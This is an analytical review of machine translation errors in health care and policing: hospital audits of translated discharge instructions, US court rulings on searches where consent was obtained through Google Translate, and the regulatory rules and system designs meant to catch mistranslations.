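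A newer model can do better in some languages and worse in others. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites a study by Rao and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT beat Google Translate in Spanish but did worse in Vietnamese and produced poor Russian.

Translation into Spanish again caused few problems in a pilot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* describes the output as clinically acceptable. Reviewers flagged one case because of regional differences in Spanish vocabulary. The researchers suggest including the patient's nationality or dialect in the prompt.

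The strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer harmful errors than any of these tools, but none of these audits measured how many fewer. None of the four language-model studies included Somali or Armenian, the languages where the need is greatest.

### Spoken translation

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 14 passages from recordings of real outpatient appointments, including every "ah", "um" and unfinished sentence. In early 2026, an investigator read each passage into Google Translate's voice mode once for each of six languages. Trained interpreters translated the original recordings. Professional translators then translated both sets back into English, and a clinician decided which errors mattered medically without knowing which language each version had been in or whether it came from the app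 or an interpreter.

| Language | Passages clinically wrong, app | Passages clinically wrong, interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All | 28 of 84 (33%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |

One doctor told a patient to do something "every morning even if you don't have a headache", but the translation read "If you don't have a headache every morning", which makes the instruction depend on the headache. In another passage, a doctor described an autoimmune disease as the body attacking itself, and the translation contained the term "self-prevention".

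The passages averaged 78.5 words, so a rate of one in three is less alarming than it would be for single sentences, but it is still about seven times the interpreters' rate. Those interpreters had taken a four-week course and did not hold national certification, and one person per language is too few to represent the profession. The Amharic interpreter made three of the four interpreters' errors. The app was tested with one investigator reading clearly into a phone, which is easier to translate than several people talking in a clinic.

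In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) got a better result for Spanish with an app built at a Texas university hospital. Clinical staff acted out three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations. Nine bilingual clinicians compared recordings of the app and of certified interpreters on scales from 1 to 5.

| Quality | App | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of medical terms | 4.75 | 4.81 |
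| Adequacy of meaning | 4.70 | 4.82 |
| Clarity | 4.36 | 4.88 |
| Fluency of speech | 3.72 | 4.86 |
| Confidence in clinical use | 4.22 | 4.82 |

The app scored close to the interpreters on meaning but well below them on delivery. It paused in odd places and gave reassurance in a mechanical rhythm. The raters may have recognised the synthetic voice, which could have lowered the app's marks.

The scripts had only 33 lines, too few to rule out rare but serious errors. If 1% of the app's translations were harmful, there would be a 72% chance that 33 lines contained none. The scripts also lacked the half-finished sentences that Feinberg and colleagues took from real appointments.

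### Why clinicians use translation apps

Most US hospitals can reach an interpreter by telephone, but often have no quick way to get a text translated. Martos and colleagues report that a written translation takes 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but usually several days, by which time an emergency patient has gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Taira and colleagues write that Google Translate has become the usual source of written translations in some hospital systems. Feinberg and colleagues describe it as the dominant tool in free and volunteer clinics, mainly because it costs nothing.

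Imperial College London describes similar findings from Ricky Odedra's research in a London children's emergency department. Staff did not consistently use professional interpreters, particularly when patients went home. They often gave families information about medicines and follow-up in English or through unverified informal translation.

These studies did not record what clinicians did when they suspected a mistake. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live voice translation in which health professionals said they had achieved their goals in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%. They take this as a sign that clinicians overestimate how well the conversation went. It could equally mean that clinicians knew the translation was poor but judged it good enough for the purpose. Deciding between these explanations would require checking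 the translations.

Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English instructions and having an interpreter explain them by phone. The patient then repeats the instructions in their own words, a method called teach-back. Teach-back can expose an error that neither side could see by reading, as long as the interpreter stays on the line. If the app that translated the instructions also translates the patient's answer, it may repeat the mistake in reverse.

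These shortages affect how much harm withholding a translation does. In UCSF's interview *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong argues that refusing to adopt machine translation may soon do more harm than using it in low-risk situations. That is plausible if patients would otherwise get only English instructions. However, patients who can't read an English sheet know they can't and may ask a relative or a pharmacist, whereas a readable mistranslation, such as one telling them to avoid soybean, gives them no reason to ask.

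### Hospital trials of live translation

Hospitals have begun to adopt live translation faster than researchers have tested it. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, a review from October 2026, describes Google Translate and ChatGPT as not yet implemented for patient care or tested on live speech, which was already out of date. In 2024, Northern Ireland's Southern Trust announced a pilot of a handheld device covering up to 108 languages in two emergency departments and in general practices (*Pocket translation device improving patient care*). Another device, Pocketalk, was in use in ten Irish hospitals, according to Digital Health's *Southampton GPs trial handheld translation device for patients*.

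In Melbourne, Monash Health is trialling a live translation tool that it is developing with the company Heidi. In *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that the tool will start with ten languages and that 45% of Monash's patients use a language other than English at home.

St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, about 26 times a day, and in July 2026 it was looking for a technological alternative (Waterford News & Star, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, 2026). That December, in the Irish Times column *Lost in translation*, Emerson (2026) presented AI translation in health care as a good news story and argued that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. The hospital does not seem to have published error rates. Even a successful trial there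 would not support such a broad conclusion, because the Seattle audit found that one system performed about as well as professionals in Spanish but failed almost completely in Somali.

Specialist Language Courses' *AI medical interpreters* describes a trial at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients each tried a human interpreter by video and an AI interpreter in simulated consultations after surgery. Digital Journal reports that flexibility and choice were the main themes when patients were asked what they wanted. Their preferences are not evidence of accuracy, because they had no way to check it.

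### Potential harm, actual harm and missing scores

Audits count errors that could harm patients, but the rate of actual injury could be well below the rate of these errors. Some patients would have remembered what the doctor said aloud, and a pharmacist might have caught other mistakes. Feinberg and colleagues did not measure adverse events or other patient outcomes, and the discharge audits assessed the texts without tracking patients.

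Nearly all this evidence also concerns what doctors tell patients. Singh and colleagues tested patients' lines too, and found that the app preserved their meaning about as well as interpreters did. But those lines were scripted, and real patients may mumble, use slang or describe symptoms in unexpected ways. A mistranslated symptom could lead the doctor to make the wrong diagnosis and act on it.

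None of the audits by Khoong, Taira, Martos, Wu, Feinberg and their colleagues recorded an estimator's scores alongside the translation errors. LingualAI shows its users feedback on translation quality, but Singh and colleagues report ratings of the audio, not a test of whether the feedback was right. The 28 sentences in the physician experiment by Mehandru and colleagues remain the closest thing to a clinical audit of an estimator.

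Researchers could fill this gap easily because the laborious labelling is already done. Garland and Berger suggested about 50 translations with errors and 50 without as a rough minimum for choosing a threshold. The Seattle audit has 77 Chinese sections with clinically impactful errors and 71 without, and 60 Vietnamese sections with such errors and 88 without. Running a current estimator on these sections would show how many with clinically impactful errors it catches and how many of the others it stops.

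## Court records and police incidents

Court cases cover far fewer translations than hospital audits, but in more detail, because witnesses testify about what each side said and understood. Most of the known cases come from traffic stops in the United States. American police usually need a warrant to search property, but they can search a car without one if the driver consents. If the driver later disputes the consent, prosecutors must prove that it was voluntary. If they fail, the judge can suppress the evidence, so the prosecution can't use it. When an officer asked for consent through a translation app, the judge has to decide what the driver understood.

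### "Can I find the car?"

The fullest account is in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, a 2018 ruling of the US District Court for the District of Kansas. At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving a car with a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on the laptop in his patrol car. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish translations on the screen and answered in Spanish or broken English.

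Wolting gave Cruz-Zamora a warning, said "Adios", and then asked if he could ask a few more questions. Cruz-Zamora eventually mentioned that he had $7,700 in cash in the car. Wolting testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his eyes and then at the car. He said Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

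Google Translate turned "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" "Buscar" means "to look for", so the Spanish means "Can I look for the car?" Translated back into English, it became "Can I find the car". Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter, testified that the Spanish was literally correct but was not the question Wolting meant to ask. A second interpreter, Johana Garcia, said that a Spanish speaker would have to make an assumption about what the question was.

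Gardner counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. He once asked "Do you have a driver for the license?", apparently repeating a garbled question about his driving licence. Just before the "yes" on the recording, Wolting asked whether he understood, and Cruz-Zamora said no. Wolting typed something else, and Cruz-Zamora said "Ah, okay" and told him to go.

No one can know what he was agreeing to. The patrol car's camera picked up the voices and the sound of typing, but nothing recorded what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen. The translation the court discussed was reconstructed from the question as Wolting remembered it.

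The remark about the money suggests that Cruz-Zamora knew Wolting was about to go into the car, but not that he knew he could refuse, and he testified that he didn't know this. The court could not tell whether he had given permission or was obeying what he took to be an order. It ruled that the government had not proved consent that was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given".

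### Basic information, consent and good faith

Courts suppress evidence to deter police misconduct, so they sometimes admit it when an officer relied in good faith on someone else's mistake. The prosecutors also argued that the mistake was Google's, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter's work either.

The Kansas court rejected this. It noted that the exception had not covered mistakes by the officer who carried out the search, and it held that Wolting's reliance on the app was unreasonable. An officer might reasonably use Google Translate to gather basic information, such as a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when the officer had more reliable options.

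This distinction fits Chow's rule. An officer can ask again if the translation garbles a driver's destination, but a driver who misunderstands a request for consent may give up a constitutional right without knowing it.

The court should have addressed the comparison with human interpreters more fully. An officer can't check an interpreter's Spanish, but an interpreter can notice a puzzled reply, ask what the driver understood, and testify later about the exact words. The court relied instead on testimony that Google Translate works word for word and can't use context. That reasoning is now dated, because current language models can use context if someone supplies it, but the officer still can't check the translation.

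The point about better options is also debatable. Wolting admitted that a live interpreter would have been more reliable but testified that he had not known one was available. His not knowing probably didn't help him, because the legal test is what a reasonable officer would have done.

A federal court in Texas had accepted the good-faith argument a year earlier, in *United States v. Salas Antuna*. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) describes how a trooper stopped a visibly anxious driver with limited English for a minor traffic offence and asked him twice about "drogas". The trooper then asked in English to search or look, pointing to his own eyes and the trunk. He also said "¿Puedo buscar?", which he had found with Google Translate. The court called the Spanish legally imprecise but considered relying on it reasonable.

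The driver in that case opened the trunk, which the Kansas court took as a sign that he had understood the English. The Spanish was also less misleading than "buscar el auto", which makes the car the thing the trooper is looking for. Without "el auto", the trooper's gesture could show where he wanted to look. Still, a driver who opens a trunk when a trooper points at it may simply be obeying.

### The unused consent form

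Appeal judges in Pennsylvania disagreed about a similar gesture. In December 2018, Trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only Spanish, and the two passed Hoy's phone back and forth to use Google Translate. If either man paused mid-sentence, the app stopped recording and started translating. It left many of Carmenates's answers untranslated, and its translation of one long answer began "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase".

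After about 12 minutes, Hoy used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates, who was standing in the cold without a jacket, said yes, walked to his car and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a black duffel bag instead and gestured for him to open it. The bags held about 39 pounds of marijuana. Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy only wanted to see the luggage and did not think he could say no. Hoy had Spanish consent forms in his patrol car but never offered Carmenates one.

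The trial judge suppressed the marijuana evidence, but a panel of three appeal judges reversed that decision in *Commonwealth v. Carmenates*, in an opinion by McLaughlin (2020). The panel emphasised that the encounter was calm and that Carmenates had opened the bag without complaint, and concluded that Google Translate had let the two men understand each other well enough. The opinion mentions neither the consent form nor the sentence about the bear. It is also inconsistent about whether Hoy had returned Carmenates's documents before asking to see the luggage, which matters because a driver can hardly leave without his licence.

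The court withdrew that decision and reheard the case with nine judges. Their opinion in the second *Commonwealth v. Carmenates*, written by Dubow (2021), upheld the suppression and found that Hoy still had the documents when he asked. The judges considered it critical that Hoy knew the app was not always accurate but left the form in his car. They also criticised him for using the vague word "see" instead of "search" or "look inside".

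The form makes Chow's rule easy to apply. If the app had withheld its translation, Hoy would have needed only a minute or so to hand over the form, so even a small chance of a misunderstanding was reason enough to withhold it.

### A question that became a statement

A translation can fail without changing the result of the case. In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (October 2021), Chief Judge Brann sharply criticised the use of Google Translate but refused to suppress the evidence. Corporal Mark Conrad had stopped Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza on a Pennsylvania highway in February 2020 and talked to her through the app on his phone. When she said her boyfriend drove a truck, the app's translation described him as "a trailer". The app translated his travel plans as "Because the one in New York goes Kentucky from fifth and leaves Texas".

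Conrad then said, "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" According to an FBI linguist, the Spanish meant "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right". The translation seems to have turned "okay", which had made the sentence a request, into part of the reason for the search. Ramirez-Mendoza said "uh-huh" and nodded, and Conrad found a large package of fentanyl. She testified that she thought he was saying he liked to check cars.

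Brann ruled that she had not consented, partly because the prosecutors called neither the linguist nor anyone else to explain the verb in the app's translation. The verb was apparently "registrar", which is standard Spanish for a police search, but Brann declined to assume that it was right. Even if the linguist's version was accurate, the app had turned a request into a more coercive statement.

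The prosecutors also argued that the app was generally reliable. Brann answered that it "need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent". In his view, a reasonable officer would have become suspicious when the app kept producing bizarre sentences. Conrad could have looked for a Spanish consent form or used the drug-sniffing dog in his patrol car.

The fentanyl remained in evidence because police can search a car without consent if they have probable cause to expect something illegal in it. Ramirez-Mendoza had shown false identification. Her car smelled strongly of air freshener, its registration was in another person's name, and it had a single key in the ignition. She also had two phones and was crossing the country quickly. Brann found that these facts together gave police probable cause.

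### Cases in which courts accepted the consent

Brann also discusses *United States v. Mendez-Bernal*, a 2020 Georgia case. The court accepted the driver's consent because the officer and the driver could communicate through an app, and a certified translation of their conversation showed that the driver had agreed.

In *United States v. Garcia-Garcia*, a Nebraska case, a court-certified translator testified that the app's Spanish could have confused the defendant, but the trial court found his consent voluntary. The appeal court affirmed in an opinion by Gruender (2020). A usable record of the conversation probably helped the prosecution in both cases.

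In the most recent appeal ruling, from July 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit rejected the appeal of Javier Ceja-Torres, a Kentucky driver who argued that any "yes" he gave resulted from defective machine translation. Casemine's *Digital Translation and Consent Searches* describes the decision as expressly approving the use of Google Translate to obtain consent. The ruling probably does not settle whether consent obtained this way is valid in other stops, because courts judge consent on all the circumstances.

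| Case | Court's view of the consent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Salas Antuna (Texas, 2017) | Accepted, with reliance in good faith | Kept |
| Cruz-Zamora (Kansas, 2018) | Rejected | Suppressed |
| Garcia-Garcia (Nebraska, appeal 2020) | Accepted | Kept |
| Mendez-Bernal (Georgia, 2020) | Accepted | Kept |
| Ramirez-Mendoza (Pennsylvania, 2021) | Rejected | Kept on other grounds |
| Carmenates (Pennsylvania, appeal 2021) | Rejected | Suppressed |
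| Ceja-Torres (Kentucky, appeal 2025) | Accepted | Kept |

### An arrest over a greeting

The best-known police incident involved a Facebook post rather than a conversation. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself holding a cup of coffee beside a bulldozer at a building site in the West Bank. His Arabic caption wished people a good morning, but Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before, and Israeli police arrested him. They realised their mistake while questioning him and let him go.

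Israeli police arrested a Palestinian over a Facebook post that said "good morning" after Facebook translated it as "attack them". Facebook admitted that its translation system had made an error (The Forward, *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'*). A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest on suspicion of incitement (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post beforehand, which police would neither confirm nor deny (Arab News, 2017, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*).

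Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) looked for the cause of the error. The caption was a single colloquial word, apparently short for a wish that God give people a good morning. Changing one letter gives a word for "slaughter them", and leaving one out gives a word that can mean "hurt". Another commenter found a rare dictionary sense of the original verb, "to attack by morning".

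The worker was in a weaker position than the drivers. Cruz-Zamora could at least say that he didn't understand, but the worker had no chance to object before the arrest because he wasn't involved when the police used the software.

### Asylum claims, police interviews and body cameras

Machine translation has also come up in asylum hearings. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes an appeal that a British immigration tribunal decided in October 2026. A witness wrote in a letter that he knew the asylum seeker from political activity in Egypt and that the man was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. He first told the judge that his daughter had translated the letter into English, but the letter ended with an offer to adapt it "to a formal affidavit format" or make the wording more neutral.

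The judge recognised this as the kind of offer a chatbot makes and asked about it. The witness explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. She had evidently left the chatbot's offer in. The judge regretted that the tribunal had noticed the offer before the appellant's own solicitors did. The Home Office's representative did not argue that the translation made the letter less reliable, since a person had been involved in checking it.

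Published decisions about machine translation in formal police interviews are hard to find. Before questioning a suspect in custody, American police must give a Miranda warning, which explains certain rights, including the right to remain silent. *Miranda Warnings Translations*, a resource from NAJIT, an American association of court interpreters, mentions an officer in Nevada who resorted to Google Translate. It also cites a study of 460 judicial opinions in which 36% of the cases involved suspects with limited English who had heard their rights only in English, so for some suspects the realistic alternative to an app has been no translation at all.

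Courts do not require human translators to be perfect. In a Colorado case, a police chaplain translated a suspect's rights into Vietnamese, the only language the suspect spoke. The trial court suppressed the suspect's statements because the translation could be considered "confusing". Justice Eid, writing for the Colorado Supreme Court, reversed that order and asked whether the translation had reasonably conveyed the suspect's rights. A machine translation with minor faults might also pass this test.

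Police are quickly adopting live translation. *Philadelphia police adopt real-time body camera translation ahead of FIFA World Cup* (6abc, 2026) covers one launch. In November 2026, the Delaware State Police introduced body cameras that translate speech in both directions in more than 50 languages (Peters, 2026, *DSP adds real-time translation capabilities to body-worn cameras*). *Colorado police officer uses body cam to communicate in Mandarin* (Gunn, 2026) describes a traffic stop in which an officer used a translating body camera.

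KIRO 7's *Redmond officer uses A.I. bodycam to translate at traffic stop* (2026) reports that the technology made for a "rather normal encounter" at another stop, in Washington state. A stop that seems normal is weak evidence that the translation was right, since Wolting also felt that Cruz-Zamora's answers were appropriate.

These cameras could, however, supply the evidence that was missing in Kansas. Because the same device translates and records, the footage should preserve both the officer's question and the translation the driver heard, so an interpreter could check the actual words.

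### Would an estimator have flagged these translations?

Nobody seems to have published estimator scores for any of these translations, so the answers here are reasoning from how the methods work.

"¿Puedo buscar el auto?" would probably have passed most estimators of its time because, like the Spanish in the invented insulin example, it is grammatical and translates each word plausibly. An AskQE-style question-based check could also miss the error, since the answer to "What does the speaker want to search?" is "the car" for both sentences. A backtranslation might have worked better, because Wolting could have noticed without knowing any Spanish that "Can I find the car" is a strange thing to ask its driver. A current language model would probably catch the mistake if told that a police officer was asking for permission.

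The driver in the Texas case seems to have understood the request even though the wording, "¿Puedo buscar?", was imprecise. If an estimator had flagged the phrase, researchers would have to decide whether to count that as a success or a false alarm.

The mistranslation of Conrad's request in the Ramirez-Mendoza case is harder to catch. The linguist's English version has the same action, car and purpose, and is so close to what Conrad said that he would probably have accepted it as a backtranslation. An estimator would have to detect that a request had become a statement and score that as a serious error, which most grading schemes would not require.

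In the Carmenates case, an estimator would have been right to pass the request to "see" the luggage, assuming the Spanish meant the same. The fault was in Hoy's English, which was too vague, and a quality score can't show an officer that kind of problem.

The nonsense about the bear and the trailer would surely have received low scores, but the officers could see that those sentences were wrong. A running tally of the scores might have been more useful. After several failures in one conversation, the next translation is more likely than average to be wrong, perhaps because the speaker has a strong accent or the road is noisy. An estimator that scores each sentence separately ignores those earlier failures. A system that counted them could withhold a request for consent even if that sentence scored well by itself.

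The Facebook caption was probably the best candidate for a warning. A system that has rarely seen a dialect word may give its translation a low probability, or produce different translations on repeated runs. One Language Log commenter got "Become them" from Google Translate, so comparing two systems would have revealed a disagreement. But if Facebook's software treated the caption as a misspelling of a common word, it may have given the wrong translation a high probability. If Facebook had withheld the translation, the police would have had an Arabic word they could not read, which an Arabic-speaking colleague could have explained in seconds.

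An estimator that compared the English version of the asylum witness's letter with the Arabic original should have marked the chatbot's closing offer as added text. It could also have checked whether "distinguished" was the witness's own word. A tribunal that receives only the English version can't make this comparison. Nobody could make it in the Kansas case either, because the typed questions are lost.

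### Why court cases are a skewed sample

Court cases can show how a translation misleads someone, but not how often it happens. A driver can ask a judge to suppress evidence only if the police found some. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers search 10,000 cars after asking for consent through a translation app. If 5% of the drivers misunderstood the request and 4% of the cars contain something illegal, only about 20 of the 500 drivers who misunderstood have any evidence to suppress. The other 480 misunderstandings are unlikely to reach a court.

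Many of the 20 would also be missing from the record. Some defendants plead guilty without challenging the search, and in other cases the police have a second legal ground for it, as they did against Ramirez-Mendoza. Bad translations are probably overrepresented among the disputes that do reach a judge, because a driver who understood the question has fewer grounds to challenge the search. The three rejections in seven cases therefore don't measure the translation error rate.

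The rulings would also make poor labels for testing an estimator. Since the prosecution has to prove consent, a court can reject it without finding that the translation was wrong, as Brann did with "registrar". A court can also accept consent after a poor translation if a gesture made the meaning clear. The testimony may also be biased, since the defendant benefits from having misunderstood and the officer from having been clear.

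All seven consent cases involved Spanish, the language in which the hospital audits found the fewest serious errors, so they don't show what happens when an officer uses an app with someone who speaks Somali or Armenian.

Most of the evidence is also old. The police cases in *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a collection from the interpreters' blog The Professional Interpreter, still date from 2017 and 2018. Translation has improved since then, which may partly explain the lack of newer examples. Court delays may also contribute, since three years passed between the Carmenates stop and the final appeal ruling. Disputes over the body cameras that police adopted in 2026 may not lead to published appeals until the end of the decade.

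## Rules, working designs and the dispute over withholding

Courts judge a translation after someone has relied on it, but hospitals and police need rules beforehand. The existing rules mostly depend on the kind of text or encounter. They require a human translator for a consent form, for example, but not for a cafeteria menu. Quality estimation assesses each translation separately, so it misses different errors than these rules do.

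### The US health rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote its rule under that section in 2024. The current text, in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

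- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

"Hold your insulin tonight" meets the second and third conditions, and probably the first. In the law firm guide *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, Nguyen (2026) expects many health care documents to meet at least one condition.

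The rule makes no exception for translations with high QE scores. A hospital can use the scores to decide which critical translations a translator should check first, but not to skip the check.

HHS used to be stricter. Slator, a translation industry news site, quotes an earlier HHS statement that hospitals using automated translation alone for written documents met their obligations only if a qualified translator reviewed the result and edited it as needed. In 2024 a commenter asked HHS to require a human check of every machine translation. Nguyen notes that HHS chose not to require this, or to make hospitals tell patients when they use machine translation.

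The review requirement fits documents better than conversations. It refers to "source documents or materials", and HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a non-binding letter, defines machine translation as text-based. Nguyen considers the law ambiguous about AI interpreting. But when a patient needs interpretation, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter, someone with proven language skills who follows interpreters' ethics. A hospital that offers only an app, even one that performs well, therefore probably breaks the rule.

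The rule also prohibits "choppy, blurry, or grainy images" in video links to interpreters but sets no minimum accuracy for translation apps.

HHS allows for emergencies, and its letter gives the example of an ambulance technician who must treat someone urgently and has no other language help. Using machine translation may be reasonable while somebody finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. For less important texts that need no review, HHS wants hospitals to warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

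The translation requirements remain in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, and HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions still apply.

Some states have added their own requirements. Nguyen reports that Texas requires disclosure when providers use AI in health care, and that California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. A California bill, AB 1242, would exclude AI without human review from the legal definitions of a qualified interpreter and translator. In August 2026, a committee held the bill back, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242*.

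### Federal agencies, police and courts

Federal policy outside health care has moved towards fewer translations and more use of machines. A presidential order made English the official language in March 2025. In the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), the Attorney General asked agencies to consider which services they could offer only in English, and encouraged "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation". The memo does not require human review. But beSpacific's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* quotes the government's own website as saying that "All translations should be checked by a competent human translator."

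The memo also recommends that translated material carry a note that the English version is authoritative. The note protects the agency more than the reader, who can't use the English version to find a mistake.

In November 2026 the Justice Department went further and told agencies that they "should strive to operate solely in English" (quoted in Political Wire, *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only*, 2026). The public can comment until 11 January (Williams, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*, 2026). In July, a group of Democratic senators had introduced a bill to protect language access at federal agencies (Maui Now, *Hirono co-sponsors bill to protect federal language access services*, 2026). The House version, the *Language Access for All Act of 2026*, would give agencies a year to ensure meaningful access.

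The order and the 2025 memo bind only federal agencies. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* stresses that they don't change the duties of organisations that receive federal money, such as local health departments.

Many police forces and state courts also receive federal money, but they now have less federal guidance on how to serve people with limited English. The 2025 memo withdrew the Justice Department's 2002 guidance for funded organisations, and the department announced in *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) that it had suspended its language-access website. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own guidance in July 2026. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act still bans discrimination by national origin in federally funded programmes, as Dynamic Language's *DHS Rescinded Its Title VI Language Access Guidance* points out.

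The Constitution gives limited help. The Attorney General's memo cites a 2004 case in which a California police force did not provide interpreters for Hmong crime victims. The court held that this was not discrimination based on national origin under the Equal Protection Clause.

American police don't seem to have any federal regulation comparable to the health rule's requirement for human review, so an officer's main legal guide is the conflicting court rulings on consent. Federal courts have stricter rules. The Court Interpreters Act requires judges to use certified interpreters, if reasonably available, in cases brought by the government, but it doesn't cover traffic stops.

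#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by use, and providers of systems for "high-risk" uses must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Translation is not on the list of high-risk uses, though some listed uses come close, such as AI that helps officials examine asylum applications. But the Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example. An app that translates an asylum seeker's spoken answers is harder to classify, because the official may judge the person's credibility from the exact words of the translation.

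A translation app in a clinic probably isn't high-risk either, unless it does something on the list, such as emergency triage, or counts as a medical device that needs outside certification. Suspects have firmer protection under a separate EU directive from 2010, which requires interpretation in criminal proceedings to be good enough to keep the proceedings fair. But police can't easily judge whether interpretation meets that standard during an interview in a language they don't speak.

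### What each approach misses

A rule based on the type of text depends on what the speaker wants to translate, while an estimator scores the resulting translation. The table applies both to examples from earlier sections, assuming the rule covers medicines and requests for consent.

| Example | Rule based on type of text | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold your insulin" translated as "keep taking it" | Sends it to a human | May release it |
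| "Good morning" translated as "attack them" | Releases it as trivial | May stop it |
| Correct translation of a medicine dose | Sends it to a human needlessly | Releases it if the score is high |
| Vague request to "see" a driver's luggage | Sends it to a human or a form | Releases it |

The rule's main weakness is that it can miss a harmless sentence that becomes dangerous only in translation, like the greeting in the Facebook caption. By contrast, the estimator may fail to detect an error in the insulin example, but the rule requires a check because the sentence is about insulin.

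A rule's effect also depends on how much of a text counts as critical. In the discharge instructions that Khoong and colleagues audited, a hospital that reviewed only the sentences about medicines would have checked 82 of the 647 sentences. It would have caught 5 of the 15 harmful translations in Spanish and 13 of the 50 in Chinese. The others were in sentences about diagnoses, appointments and when to come back. Treating the whole sheet as critical, as Section 1557 probably requires, would cover those sentences too, but a translator would have to check all 647.

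The two can work together in Chow's rule, with the type of text setting how bad an error would be and the estimator supplying the chance of one. Under Section 1557, though, the estimator can make the final decision only for texts that don't need human review.

### Designs in use or proposed

#### Routing by score

Translation companies already use scores to decide which sentences need an editor. Bittlingmayer, whose company ModelFront sells such a system, describes the workflow in *A practical guide to machine translation quality prediction*. A machine translates every new segment, and a second model, trained on the customer's past edits, predicts whether a professional would change the translation. Only segments that fail this check go to an editor. Bittlingmayer writes that buyers translate up to ten times more content this way at the same quality, but gives no error rates.

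The method suits a manufacturer with a large archive of manuals better than a hospital ward. Bittlingmayer advises against it for one-off uses and recommends it only for customers who can automate millions of words a year. It also needs a separate threshold for each combination of language, type of content and model version, so a hospital with 20 languages and four types of content would need 80. Experts would have to label about 200,000 translations to set them, based on the earlier estimate of about 2,500 per threshold for a 2% rate of harm. A new version of the app could make much of that work obsolete.

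The system labels passing segments "Translated" or "Confirmed", as if a person had checked them. This setting would be risky in a hospital, which could no longer tell which translations had received the human review that Section 1557 requires.

#### Fixed phrases

A hospital or police force can have people translate predictable sentences in advance. The Spanish consent forms in Trooper Hoy's patrol car are an example. BabelDr, developed by the University of Geneva with the city's university hospitals, does something similar for speech. It matches what a doctor says to the closest sentence in a fixed set and shows that sentence to the doctor. If the doctor approves it, the patient receives the stored human translation.

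A fixed phrase set lets people review translations before the conversation, when there is time. Two hundred sentences in 20 languages make 4,000 translations, which stay valid when the app changes. The system withholds everything outside the set, so nobody has to rely on a quality score. But the patient's answers are much harder to predict. Phrase sets therefore work best for questions that a patient can answer by nodding, pointing or holding up fingers, and poorly for open questions, such as what a new pain feels like.

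#### Reading back before sending

An app can also show the sender a transcript and a backtranslation before sending a message. These can expose some errors in speech recognition and translation. But a sender who must approve every sentence may start approving them without checking. The app could instead ask for approval only when a sentence contains a number, a medicine, a negation or a request for consent.

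#### Warnings and disclaimers

Neither the warning that HHS recommends for less important texts nor California's disclaimer identifies which translations are doubtful. A patient who sees the same notice on every page has no more reason to question the wrong instruction than the right ones. A general disclaimer might still encourage some patients to ask for an interpreter.

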